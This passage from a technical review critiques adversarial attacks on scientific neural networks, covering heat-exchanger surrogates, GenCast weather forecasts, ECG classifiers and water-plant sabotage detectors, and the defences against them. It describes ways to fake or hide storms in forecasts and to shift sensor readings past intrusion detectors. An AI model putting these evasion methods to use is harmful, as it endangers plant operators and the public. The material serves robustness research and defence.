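$$E_{\text{new}}\ge E_{\text{pred}}-\lVert G(x+\delta)-G(x)\rVert-\lVert F(x)-G(x)\rVert$$

If a surrogate's prediction is initially 2% off, and it then changes by 60% while the true solution changes by 28%, the new prediction is off by at least 30%. All percentages are relative to the same quantity.

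The right measure depends on what the perturbation represents. If the inlet speed has really changed, only the recomputed solution is correct. If an intruder has falsified the speed reading while the plant runs as before, $E_{\text{old}}$ measures how badly the surrogate misleads the operators. But a conventional solver given the same false reading would mislead them too, so only $E_{\text{new}}$ shows whether the network adds an error of its own.

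### Four surrogates for a heat exchanger

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, from March 2026, uses $E_{\text{pred}}$. The researchers trained four neural operators on 1,236 simulations of a heat exchanger and tested them on another 310. The 102 inputs are the incoming fluid's speed and temperature and the heat flux (heat entering per square metre each second) at 100 points along a wall. The outputs are the pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. On unaltered inputs, the prediction error was 1.3–1.5%, measured as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the correct output vector.

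The attack may replace one, three, five or ten of the inputs. It uses differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones by adding the difference between two candidates to the best one so far. A new candidate replaces an old one if it moves the prediction further. The search needs no gradients and takes about two minutes per input. An attack counts as successful if the prediction moves by more than 30%.

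| Surrogate | Success, one input | Success, three inputs | Success, ten inputs | Largest change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 62.8% |

Random replacements from the same range succeeded for fewer than 9% of test cases, even with 50 tries each. The average change they caused was between 5% and 23%, depending on the surrogate and the number of inputs.

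The researchers take the gap between the effects of searched and random input changes as proof of a structural weakness in the networks. However, a search would also find changes with larger effects than random ones on a perfect simulator, because a heat exchanger responds more strongly to some inputs than to others.

The same objection applies to their diagnostic, the effective perturbation dimension. If $s_i$ is the length of the change in the output per unit change in input $i$, then

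$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The measure $d_{\text{eff}}$ ranges from 1, if only one input matters, to 102, if all matter equally. It was about 32 for MIMONet, 31 for NOMAD, 4.4 for S-DeepONet and 1.0 for POD-DeepONet. A low value means that an attacker can do most of the possible damage by changing only a few inputs. POD-DeepONet avoids the worst damage despite its low value because it reacts weakly and builds each field from only 32 fixed patterns. The study does not report $d_{\text{eff}}$ for the real exchanger, so we cannot tell which of the four networks has the most realistic sensitivities.

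### How far the true answer moves

The researchers say that their altered inputs comply with physical constraints, but the search only requires each replaced value to lie within one standard deviation of that input's average over the training data. This standard deviation reflects how much the training conditions vary, not the measurement uncertainty.

The permitted range for the inlet speed is 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, while the training data run from 4.0 to 5.0. An attack can therefore lower a speed of 5.0 to 4.25, a change of 2.9 standard deviations. If the flow meter were accurate to 1%, the change would be 15 times its error.

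If the pressure drop scales with the square of the speed, this change reduces it by 28%, and going from 4.0 to 4.77 increases it by 42%. A perfect surrogate would reproduce both effects, and the second would count as a successful attack if the rest of the output changed as much.

The square law may be too steep here. An appendix describes the flow as laminar, meaning free of turbulence. In a long straight channel, the pressure drop of a laminar flow is proportional to the speed, so the two changes would be 15% and 19%. Obstacles and the region near the inlet bring the relation closer to a square law, so the true figures probably lie between these and the square-law figures.

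Another complication is that the study's formula measures percentage changes in the network's own outputs, which the researchers rescaled to run from −1 to 1, with zero in the middle of the range. Successful attacks changed the pressure field by 51–73% on average. These figures can hardly refer to absolute pressure, because pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, and changes that large would exceed 50,000 pascals. On the rescaled range, a uniform pressure of 100,800 pascals that rises by 200 pascals changes by 52%, compared with 0.2% in ordinary units. A legitimate response could therefore look much larger or smaller than 28%.

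The researchers also tried single-input attacks made for one surrogate on the other three. All four are accurate on ordinary inputs, so a change in the true solution should appear in all their predictions. The attacks made for MIMONet and NOMAD fit this pattern, succeeding at least as often on every other surrogate as on the one they were made for. This evidence is thin, since the percentages suggest that these comparisons used only about 8 and 11 attacks. Attacks made for S-DeepONet succeeded 83% of the time on S-DeepONet but only 2–6% of the time on the others, so its predictions for those inputs are probably wrong, whether or not the true solution changed.

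In the appendices, the researchers measure every change against the clean prediction and report no solver runs on altered inputs, so it is unclear how much of the reported error is real. One theorem shows that as a surrogate's outputs and slopes approach the true ones, the change an attacker can cause approaches the change in the true solution. The researchers conclude that accurate surrogates are inevitably vulnerable. The theorem also means that a perfect surrogate would fail their test wherever the physics is sensitive enough. Running the solver on 50 attacked cases would show directly how much of the error is real, and at 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, it would take two or three days.

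### One point out of place

According to the study, every heat-flux profile in the data is a sine curve with a maximum between 8,000 and 20,000 watts per square metre. The 102 inputs therefore depend on only three numbers: the speed, the temperature and the height of the curve. But the attack can change one of the 100 flux values without changing its neighbours.

On a curve that peaks at 14,000, the points next to the peak are at about 13,993, and the lowest value the search can substitute for the peak is 6,285. This passes a range check, because any flux between 0 and 20,000 is possible. A slightly better check subtracts the average of the two neighbours from each value. On the study's unaltered sine curves, the result stays within about 10 of zero, but at the altered point it is about −7,700. Even if every reading had a random error of 2%, the result at the altered point would be more than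 20 standard deviations from zero.

The researchers argue that their inputs would also pass a check based on the Mahalanobis distance, the covariance formula that MiniFool uses for correlated errors. They count at most one unit of squared distance for each altered value. This is correct for independent inputs, but neighbouring flux values are almost perfectly correlated, so the formula gives a very large distance for a dent in the profile.

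They also state that the altered inputs lie within the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training inputs. A weighted average of sine curves with the same shape is another such curve, so a dented profile lies outside this set.

The appendix on normalisation gives a single mean and standard deviation for all 100 flux values, so the permitted range does not follow the curve. Where the flux should be 2,000, the search can only insert values more than three times that. The reported mean of 12,588 is well above the average of about 8,900 that the described curves would give, so the real profiles may differ from the formula. The neighbour check would still work on any smooth profile.

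A new inlet speed or temperature would pass this check, since both vary independently in the training data. But such an input describes a legitimate operating condition with a different true answer. The study's attacks therefore either use valid inputs without computing the new answer, or use flux profiles that a simple check would reject.

An intruder only has to pass the checks a plant actually has, so a plant that monitors only ranges would accept the dented profile. Checking the outputs would catch many attacks. The researchers flagged predictions more than three standard deviations from the usual ones. All successful single-input attacks passed this check, as a correct prediction for another normal operating condition would. Of the attacks that altered three or more inputs, at most 28% passed, and none of those against S-DeepONet did. The abstract's statement that the attacks are "completely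 undetectable by standard validation metrics" therefore holds only for single-input attacks.

### Putting the solver inside the attack

Sun's method, first posted in October 2025 and later revised, maximises the error against the recomputed solution. If $e=F(x+\delta)-G(x+\delta)$ is the current error, the gradient of half its squared length is

$$(J_F-J_G)^\top e$$

where $J_F$ and $J_G$ contain the slopes of the surrogate's and the solver's outputs with respect to the input. If the two respond alike, the gradient vanishes, however sensitive both are. A common alternative rates a surrogate as stable when $J_F$ alone is small. That rewards a network for ignoring changes to which the real system responds.

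At each step, the attack runs the surrogate and the solver on the same altered input and subtracts their outputs. It then backpropagates the difference through both, moves the input along the gradient, and projects it back into the norm budget. The solver therefore has to be differentiable or have the adjoint method described earlier. If it has neither, the attack can still recompute the correct answer at every step and use only the surrogate's gradient.

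Sun tested the method on three standard problems. Burgers' equation describes a simple one-dimensional flow that can form steep fronts. Darcy flow is the steady seepage of a fluid through a porous material, with a map of the material's permeability as the input. The third is a two-dimensional flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The table shows the error, measured against the recomputed solution, after attacks that maximised different errors.

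| Problem and budget | Attack on $E_{\text{pred}}$ | Attack on $E_{\text{old}}$ | Attack on $E_{\text{new}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 cells | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 cells | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, making the budget eight times larger did not help the attacks that used the old answers. The larger budget presumably let them move the prediction further, but the true solution moved with it. On Darcy flow, Sun also tried an attack that maximises how badly the predicted field violates the equation, but the final error stayed at about 0.0245 for every budget. A field that nearly satisfies the equation can still be far from the solution, so this violation is a poor guide to the real error.

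Differentiating the solver does not always give the strongest attack. At the largest Navier–Stokes budget, a version that left out part of the solver's gradient caused a higher average error.

Most of the altered inputs are valid by construction. In the Darcy problem, each cell has a permeability of either 3 or 12, and the attack only switches cells between these values, changing at most about 12% of the map. In the Navier–Stokes problem, the surrogate takes ten successive frames of the flow as input. The attack changes only the first frame and the solver computes the other nine from it, so the later frames are physically consistent with the change.

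That first frame shows the vorticity, or local rotation. The solver derives the velocity from it through a stream function, which keeps the flow incompressible. On a domain that repeats in both directions, the vorticity must also average zero. Sun's description does not include this condition, and the solver does not use the average when it computes the velocity. Subtracting each perturbation's average from it would enforce the condition.

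The attacks on Burgers and Navier–Stokes added rapid oscillations to smooth initial fields. The solver can handle the resulting fields, but they may be rare in practice. Limiting how quickly the perturbation varies in space would make the results more relevant to ordinary use.

### Training on recomputed answers

Sun uses the attacks to improve the surrogate. For each batch of training inputs, the algorithm attacks the current network, runs the solver on the altered inputs to get the correct answers, and updates the network on these pairs. It then attacks the updated network on the next batch, so each attack targets the weaknesses that remain.

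On Burgers' equation, an attack raised half the squared error by 0.0092 before this training and by 0.0031 after it. After training on random perturbations with recomputed answers, the increase was 0.0080. When the random perturbations kept their old answers, it was 0.043, almost five times that of the original network. Keeping the old answers, which is the usual practice, trained the network not to respond to input changes that alter the solution. On Darcy flow, this practice did no such harm, perhaps because the random changes altered the solution much less. Sun's method still did best, reducing the increase by about 80%.

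In one comparison, most of the benefit came from the solver's slopes. After each method had trained for 7.4 hours, the average error on 50 Burgers datasets unlike the training data was 2.3% with the full method, 4.0% without the solver's slopes, and 4.3% with attacks on the old prediction.

On Darcy flow, the training reduced accuracy on inputs like the original ones. On Burgers' equation, Sun's method had the lowest worst-case error on unfamiliar inputs, but training on randomly perturbed inputs with solver answers had the lowest on familiar ones. The Navier–Stokes test ran only six rounds of training, after which the error fell on 1,015 of 1,442 datasets.

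Memory and computing time are the main obstacles for larger problems. The Navier–Stokes solver takes 4,000 small time steps, and passing a gradient back through them means storing or recomputing every intermediate state. Storing one number per grid point at every time step takes about 1 gigabyte for a grid of 256 by 256 points, but 250 gigabytes for the three-dimensional equivalent. Estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time would take 131,072 solver runs for each step of the attack, even in two dimensions.

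Another defence takes less computation because it needs only ordinary solver runs. In *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (April 2026), Roy, Chakraborty and Alam combine active learning, which chooses new training examples where the network is weak, with a filter on the input. All three had worked on the heat-exchanger study, but this time they measured the network's error under attack against the solution recomputed for the altered input.

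The experiments used Burgers' equation on 64 grid points, with 600 simulations for each method. The attack adds a smooth bump to the initial condition, up to 0.3 high and about 20 points wide. Active learning starts with 50 simulations of smooth inputs. In each round, differential evolution finds the bumps that cause the largest errors, and the solver computes the answers for 20 new inputs. Some of these inputs contain such bumps, and 30% to 70% are smooth. The smooth share rises whenever accuracy on clean inputs drops.

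The filter is an autoencoder that compresses the 64 input values into 32 numbers and expands them again. The network then receives a mixture of the filtered and original inputs, in proportions learned during training.

| Method | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth inputs only | 3.27% | 12.15% |
| Random bumps added | 3.97% | 4.53% |
| Filter, smooth inputs only | 2.59% | 2.64% |
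| Active learning | 1.69% | 1.74% |
| Active learning and filter | 1.21% | 0.83% |

The true solution seems to change noticeably with the input in Roy and colleagues' simulations, although they argue that it barely changes and that a filter can therefore safely remove the perturbation. With their viscosity, diffusion alone would lower the peak of such a bump by only about a quarter by the end of the simulation, so a filter that erased the bump would produce a wrong answer. Their filter probably helps in some other way, because 32 numbers are plenty to describe so wide a bump, and the filter also improved accuracy on clean inputs.

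The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the search could choose a bump of height zero, so a complete search on the same inputs could never end below the clean error. The two figures may come from different inputs, or the search may have missed the worst bumps. Roy and colleagues acknowledge the other limits, including the use of a single one-dimensional equation, one training run per method, and the same type of attack in training and testing. The drop from 12.15% to 0.83% is promising, but it needs to be tested with a stronger attack, such as Sun's.

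### False storms in AI weather forecasts

Weather models are learned simulators on a much larger scale. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked Google's GenCast, then the top performer on a common forecasting benchmark. GenCast receives two successive states of the global atmosphere, predicts the state 12 hours later, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. Each state has more than five million values on 65,160 grid points. The attack alters the two input states so that the forecast for a chosen place two days later shows extreme weather.

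GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 steps, which is too many to differentiate through. The attack approximates them with two steps, and it draws new noise in each of its 50 iterations so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one random start.

Meteorologists compute each atmospheric state by combining observations with a short-range forecast. The difference between that forecast and the final state, called the background error, indicates how uncertain the values are. Imgrund and colleagues estimated its standard deviation for each variable and capped the added noise at 0.25% of it. They reasoned that about 100 satellites supply data, so one satellite accounts for about 1% of the observation error on average, and they chose a smaller figure to be cautious. After each step, the attack applies the projection

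$$\delta\leftarrow(\delta-\mu_v)\,\frac{\min(\varepsilon,\,s_v)}{s_v}$$

Here $\mu_v$ and $s_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation to variable $v$ over the whole grid, and $\varepsilon$ is the cap. The perturbation therefore cannot warm the planet as a whole, and its typical size stays tiny.

The cap applies to the grid as a whole, so a single value could change by more than the cap. If a variable's entire perturbation were at one grid point, the value there could change by about 255 times the cap, which is still only about 0.6 standard deviations of the background error.

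According to the paper's abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments it could change every grid value by a very small amount.

In tests on 100 cities at random times in 2022, the attack at full budget raised the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second on average, the temperature by 24.6 °C, and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 millimetres. Much less noise was enough to make a forecast extreme, meaning beyond the 99th percentile of yearly maximum deviations. Wind and temperature needed about 0.08% noise, and rain needed less than 0.05%. The attack could also hide real events. With altered data, GenCast no longer predicted the rain that Cyclone Amphan brought to land in 2020, and its forecast put Hurricane Katrina's landfall away from New Orleans.

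Imgrund and colleagues tested whether a defender who knows the normal variance of the data exactly could detect the attacks by checking for an increase in variance. The test would detect 3.07% of the wind attacks, 2.96% of the temperature attacks and 0.20% of the rain attacks. Two older attacks needed so much more noise that the test would detect between 46% and nearly 100% of them. The low rates apply to perturbations just large enough to produce an extreme forecast, not to the full budget that produced the 30.7 metres per second.

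A variance test is also poorly suited to detecting this kind of attack. Adding independent noise with a tenth of the normal standard deviation raises the total standard deviation by only 0.5%. Like the combined p-value in the MiniFool paper, the test does not measure the direction of the changes. A defender could instead compute the most damaging pattern for each major city and check whether the data contain it. This would take far more computation, and natural errors might sometimes resemble one of the patterns.

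Imgrund and colleagues discuss the attack's practical limits. The attack needs the model's weights, which are public for many leading weather models. It edits the finished atmospheric state, whereas a real intruder would control only some of the observations that go into it. Forecasters also update their predictions continually, so the intruder would have to keep up the deception. In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) also steered an AI weather model's forecasts towards chosen targets with small changes to the initial conditions.

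Tampering with satellite data doesn't change the weather, so the original forecast is a fair standard for measuring the harm. But comparing against it doesn't show whether the harm comes from a flaw in GenCast, since small disturbances also grow in the real atmosphere. Imgrund and colleagues did not run a conventional physics-based forecast from the altered data. It would be surprising if such a model turned these tiny changes into hurricane-force winds within two days, but someone would have to run one to confirm this.

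They consider conventional forecasts as a defence but find them insufficient. If forecasters ran one only when the AI predicted extreme weather, they would miss storms that an attack had hidden. A disagreement between the two forecasts would not prove tampering either, because AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately than conventional ones.

The attack does not enforce atmospheric balance. Away from the equator, large-scale winds roughly follow the pressure field, a relation called geostrophic balance. At middle latitudes, a wind change of 1 metre per second corresponds to a change in the pressure gradient of about 12 pascals per 100 kilometres. The attack can change the wind without changing the pressure. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints include no strict physical dependencies and that such inconsistencies might reveal an attack. They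 add that measurement errors also break these relations in real data.

The imbalance would be very hard to detect at any single point. If the background error of the wind were 1 metre per second, the budget would allow typical changes of 0.0025 metres per second, which correspond to a pressure gradient of 0.03 pascals per 100 kilometres. A test that combined data from the whole grid would be more likely to detect the imbalance. An attacker could evade even that test by using the projection for linear equations to enforce geostrophic balance at every step, since the balance is a linear relation between wind and pressure. Nobody has yet measured how much this would weaken the attack.

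## How far the modifications carry over between sciences

The projection used for electricity readings could also keep wind and pressure balanced in weather data, and only the matrix $A$ would have to change. Whoever writes the new matrix has to know where on Earth the balance holds.

An algorithm carries over to another science if it runs on that science's data. A constraint model, which consists of the constraints, the measurement uncertainties and the rule for what counts as a wrong answer, carries over only if it is also true there. Each modification needs a different part of this model. Projection needs the constraint equations, and a penalty also needs weights and tolerances. The uncertainty-weighted cost needs a $\sigma$ for every feature and the correlations between errors. An attack on a physical cause needs a simulator.

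All of these programs still run when given the wrong physics. If a projection uses the pipe layout of the wrong waterworks, it produces readings that balance for that layout and gives no error message.

### One attack in five sciences

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Is AI Robust Enough for Scientific Research?*, ran plain FGSM on networks from five scientific fields without a constraint model. They used no projection, penalty or measurement uncertainties. For comparison, they added random noise of the same size.

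| Field | Network's task | Change to the attacked inputs | Result of FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate modelling | Forecast 20 weather variables worldwide | 0.05, "roughly 5%" | False wind patterns, larger errors than with noise |
| Quantum chemistry | Predict energy and forces of methane | 0.05, about 1% | Severe errors, larger than with noise |
| Fluid dynamics | Predict air pressure on a wing section | 3% | Errors mostly above 10%, up to 20% (noise: mostly below 10%) |
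| Quantum chromodynamics | Predict pressure of hot nuclear matter | 0.005 or 0.01 GeV | Larger errors than with noise at most temperatures |
| Wireless communication | Choose an antenna beam | 0.2 dBm, about 5% | Data rate fell from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second |

The percentages are hard to compare. The weather network, FourCastNet, normally takes standardised inputs, so 0.05 probably means 5% of each variable's standard deviation. Surface temperature has a standard deviation of about 20 °C over the globe and the year, so 5% of that is about 1 °C. If 0.05 instead meant 5% of the temperature itself, the change would be about 14 °C at a typical 288 kelvin.

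FourCastNet predicts the weather six hours ahead and uses its own output as the next input. Zhang and colleagues started from ten dates in 2018 and perturbed the input at every step, so they also altered the network's intermediate forecasts. An intruder who falsified satellite data could not tamper with those forecasts directly. The attack changed wind, temperature and pressure independently, so nothing kept them in balance.

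In the methane test, FGSM has no equation to violate because any arrangement of the molecule's five atoms is a possible input. But moving the atoms changes the correct energy and forces, so Zhang and colleagues recalculated both with VASP, a quantum-mechanical program, and compared the network's predictions with the new results. The recalculated energy corresponds to $E_{\text{new}}$ in the previous section. This recalculation makes the methane test the most convincing of the five.

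The 1% figure is still misleading because it is a percentage of the atoms' coordinates, which depend on where the origin lies. If the coordinates are in ångströms, the usual unit for this software, each atom moves by 0.05 Å along every axis. When a bonded carbon and hydrogen atom move in opposite directions, the distance between them can change by 0.17 Å, or 16% of the bond length. The network was trained on only 160 geometries, which may have included few bonds stretched that far.

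The wing network, NNfoil-C, learned from the equations of frictionless flow instead of from example solutions. It takes 16 inputs: two coordinates, the Mach number, the angle of attack and 12 numbers that describe the wing's shape. Zhang and colleagues attacked only the coordinates of 200 points on the wing's surface, because small changes to the other inputs can alter the actual flow. Choosing which inputs to attack required knowledge of aerodynamics that FGSM does not include.

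It also did not enforce the constraint that the points stay on the wing's surface. The points move while the wing's shape stays the same, so some may end up inside the wing, where there is no air. Suppose a point lies halfway along the wing section, at a height of 5% of the section's length. A change of 3% moves it lengthwise by 1.5% of that length and vertically by 0.15%. The true pressure usually differs little over such a short distance, but it can differ a lot if there is a shock wave between the two positions. The study's reference pressures are those on the wing surface, so some of the measured error could be a real difference in pressure.

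Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the force that binds quarks. In this test, the network takes a temperature and returns the effective masses of the particles in a hot plasma, from which standard formulas give the pressure. Because temperature is the only input, an attack cannot break any relation between inputs. The altered temperature only has to stay within the range of the reference calculations, so Zhang and colleagues kept the changes small.

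With one input, FGSM can only raise or lower it. At 0.24 GeV, random noise caused a larger error than FGSM. The noise error is an average over both directions, so FGSM must have moved the input in the direction that caused the smaller error. FGSM uses the slope at the starting point to set the direction, but further out the error grew faster in the other direction. Testing both directions would have found the larger error without a gradient.

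Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they recomputed the true pressure at the altered temperature. In an ideal gas of massless particles, pressure grows with the fourth power of temperature, so raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.255 GeV raises the pressure by about 8%. If they kept the old pressure as the reference, even a perfect network would show an error of about that size.

The wireless network helps a phone choose among 16 beam directions after measuring only three. The attack cut its data rate by 27%, to about that of a conventional method that sweeps through the beams. Here a wrong answer can be defined practically, as a slower connection. The comparison favours the conventional method, though, because Zhang and colleagues exposed it only to random noise.

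The attack may also have changed inputs that no radio signal can affect. The phone measures one narrow beam at a time, and software fills in a default value for the others. An FGSM step on the whole input would change those default values too. Stein and colleagues left such default values unchanged in their attack on jet data, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention doing so.

A side experiment tested randomised networks as a possible defence on the Poisson equation, a standard equation for fields such as electric potential. Training a randomised network adjusts only the last layer and leaves the other weights random. Under the largest attack, the mean squared error changed by 38% for the randomised network and by 406% for an ordinary one. These figures are relative to each network's error before the attack, which the study doesn't give, so a network that was inaccurate to begin with could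 look robust. Zhang and colleagues removed points that the attack had moved outside the equation's domain, the only check of this kind they describe.

### Why the failures differed

The preprint describes the vulnerability as "a broad and general characteristic of AI systems". The journal version, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), adds that the failure patterns vary between the five fields and suggests that the vulnerabilities are domain specific. Both can be true, since every network can have weak points but fail in ways that depend on the task.

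But besides their physics, the tests differed in the kind of network, the size of the perturbations and the measure of error. The number of inputs also ranged from one temperature to more than 20 million weather values, which affects how much worse an attack is than noise. In the linear case described earlier, an attack on $n$ inputs has about $\sqrt n$ times the effect of noise, which is 1 for the temperature, about 4 for methane's 15 coordinates, and about 4,500 for the weather data.

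Real networks are not linear, so these ratios are only a rough guide. They show that the gap between attack and noise would vary between fields even if the physics had no effect. Zhang and colleagues similarly warn that random noise is more likely to match the gradient in problems with few inputs. To isolate the effect of the field, one would have to express every perturbation in units of measurement uncertainty, enforce each field's constraints and recompute the answers, and the networks would still differ.

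The study establishes that FGSM finds damaging inputs for very different kinds of scientific network. It is much weaker evidence about how often real data could cause the same damage, because that depends on the constraint models, which are almost entirely missing.

### Smooth changes to heart traces

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a voltage over time. PGD works poorly on ECGs because it moves each voltage up or down by a fixed step, so the trace jumps wherever the sign of the gradient changes. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, found that this produced square-wave artefacts that no heart would generate, a problem that has little to do with conservation laws.

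Their solution is to smooth the perturbation inside the attack:

$$x'=x+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \theta * K_j$$

The attack adjusts $\theta$, a list with one number per time step. The operation $*$ replaces each number with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights $K_j$ that follow a bell curve. The formula averages the results over $m$ bell curves of different widths. For example, five equal weights would shrink a perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 to a fifth of its size, but leave a constant shift unchanged.

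The attack computes its gradient through the smoothing, so it searches for slow changes that fool the network. Smoothing only afterwards could remove the changes that fool it. Optimizing through the smoothing is mathematically the same as perturbing a cause $z$ and computing $x=G(z)$, although $\theta$, the perturbation before smoothing, has no physical meaning. Smoothing also keeps the perturbation within the norm budget, because an average can't exceed the largest number in it.

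Han and colleagues attacked a network that sorts recordings from a single pair of electrodes into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms and noise. The network was about 88% accurate. The smoothed attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings it had classified correctly.

Two clinicians assigned the original and altered traces to the same class in 98.6% of 250 pairs, which supports counting the network's new diagnoses as wrong. When asked to pick out the altered trace in 100 pairs, they were right 95% of the time for PGD and 62% of the time for the smoothed attack.

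The heart-rhythm specialist was right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who guessed would do at least that well in only about 0.2% of such tests. The smoothed traces are therefore much harder to spot, but Han and colleagues go too far in calling them indistinguishable. The altered traces probably still contain something that a real ECG does not.

*ECGadv* (2019) instead includes a measure of the perturbation's smoothness in the attack's objective. Three cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, probably because they judged the rhythm by the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes were in the valleys. They thought the changes might be instrument noise. Their agreement therefore confirms the correct diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that a heart could produce the trace.

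Later work has kept the smoothing and added to it. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025), the attack perturbs a compressed representation of the ECG, and a decoder network turns the result back into a trace. This draws the trace towards patterns in the training data, with the same risks as other constraints learned from data. Smoothed perturbations are also still used to test defences. *CPR* (Jia and Liao, 2025), for example, uses them to test a network trained to rely on the shape of the heartbeat instead of on artefacts.

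Even within cardiology, the constraint model for one recording device may be incomplete for another. A standard hospital ECG has 12 leads (voltages measured in different directions), and some are related by exact equations. For example, lead II equals the sum of leads I and III. An attack that adds a separate smooth perturbation to each lead breaks this equation. The projection used for meter readings would restore it, and smoothing all leads with the same weights afterwards would preserve it.

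### Correlated changes to industrial sensors

*FEVA-ICS*, a benchmark published by Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues in June 2026, adapts attacks to industrial control data. They tested 14 detectors that check sensor readings for signs of sabotage, using data from a real water-treatment testbed and a simulated water network. They also developed an attack, CorrShift, that needs no gradient and relies only on whether the detector raises an alarm.

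CorrShift adds a constant amount to each sensor's readings over a short period, in proportion to the range of that sensor's readings. It shifts the readings of positively correlated sensors in the same direction and those of negatively correlated sensors in opposite directions. The attack keeps readings within their valid ranges and does not change the recorded states of pumps and valves.

Those last two constraints hold exactly. The correlations are only a substitute for the plant's physics, which Ghosh and colleagues did not model because it is complex and they lacked the details. Suppose a water main supplies two branches, whose flows at three moments are 1 and 1, then 3 and 1, then 1 and 3. The main's flow is their sum, which is 2, then 4, then 4. The readings on all three meters have a range of 2, and the main's flow is positively correlated with the flow in each branch. An attack that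 starts from the main's meter therefore raises all three readings by the same amount. Total outflow rises twice as much as inflow, so the two no longer match.

The correlations can also be unreliable. For the simulated network, the attack calculates them from only eight readings at a time. With so few readings, two unrelated sensors would typically show a correlation of about 0.4, positive or negative, by chance. The published algorithm uses only the sign of each correlation, so a chance correlation counts as much as a physical one.

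The constraint on changes over time has a similar gap. A constant shift is smooth within each stretch of readings, but it can jump between one stretch and the next. The most robust detector may have kept an accuracy of 67% because it averages over more readings than one stretch contains, so different shifts in neighbouring stretches would partly cancel.

Accuracy fell below 4% for nine of the 14 detectors. Five of these fell to zero, meaning that they missed every malicious record and raised an alarm for every normal one. One convolutional network had been 99.7% accurate before the attack.

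Ghosh and colleagues also say that a second detector, a support vector machine, remained somewhat robust. Under attack, it caught every malicious record, but its accuracy was 12%, the same as the share of malicious records in the data. It was evidently raising an alarm for every record, which would make it useless to the plant's operators.

CorrShift beat FGSM and PGD on most detectors. The more likely of the two reasons Ghosh and colleagues give is that CorrShift gets feedback from the real detector, while the gradient attacks used a substitute. Their other reason, CorrShift's attention to industrial constraints, is doubtful because a constraint only removes options from an attack. The attacks also had different perturbation limits. The benchmark does not measure how often the altered readings violate the water balance, so we can't tell how many of the successful attacks were physically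 possible.

### What each field had to supply

The table adds the main cases from earlier sections. "Exact" means that the attack satisfies the constraint as written, though the constraint may itself be an approximation.

| Domain | Main constraint | Modification used | Exact or approximate | Supplied by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate modelling | Wind and pressure stay in balance | None | Not enforced | Perturbation size |
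| Quantum chemistry | Plausible geometry, new correct answer | Recomputed answer | Answer approximate, geometry not enforced | Quantum-mechanical method |
| Fluid dynamics | Points stay on the wing | Fixed shape and flow conditions | Fixed inputs exact, surface not enforced | Which inputs to fix |
| Quantum chromodynamics | Temperature within the reference range | Small step | Probably exact | Reference calculations |
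| Wireless communication | Only measured signals change | None described | Unclear | Measurement format |
| Electrocardiograms | Smooth trace, same diagnosis | Smoothed perturbation | Approximate | Smoothing widths, clinicians' judgements |
| Industrial control | Valid ranges, fixed actuators, water balance | Clipping, protected features, correlated shifts | First two exact, balance approximate | Sensor ranges, list of actuators |
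| Power grids | Currents balance | Solving for dependent readings | Exact for linear equations | Grid layout, tolerances |
| Water leaks | Laws of pipe flow | Simulated leak | Exact within the simulator | Model of the pipe network |
| Neutrino astronomy | Light changes within uncertainty | Uncertainty-weighted cost | Approximate | Uncertainty of each pixel |
| Collider physics | Distributions and correlations stay similar | Costs for the whole dataset | Approximate | Features, weights and caps |

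The exact entries mostly come from fields where researchers could express the constraint as a range, a linear equation or a simulator. But an exact constraint may be incomplete. For example, CorrShift never gives a sensor an impossible value, but its changes to the data can still violate conservation of mass by adding water.

The last column can also change within one field. The review of smart grids by Zhang and colleagues lists physical laws, system structure and existing detectors among the features that distinguish attacks on power systems. The structure varies, although the laws are the same everywhere. When an operator disconnects a power line, the equations between the remaining readings change, so a matrix $A$ built before the change may be wrong. In collider physics, Bechtle and colleagues used different weights for Higgs events and jets.

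### Testing claims of general applicability

Developers of several attacks cite results on other datasets as evidence that their methods are general. Flek and colleagues, for example, conclude from tests on handwritten digits and collider data that MiniFool has "general applicability". For the digits, they set each pixel's uncertainty equal to its brightness and did not keep the altered pixels within the original greyscale range.

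This uncertainty model doesn't describe the errors a camera or a pen makes. As with the dark pixels in the IceCube images, the attack can't add stray marks to a black background, although real handwriting has many of them. It can change a bright pixel a lot, even though a scanner might measure that pixel very precisely. The test shows that the optimiser works on images, but Flek and colleagues acknowledge that when the uncertainties are unknown, the attack parameter $s$ gives only a relative score without a statistical interpretation.

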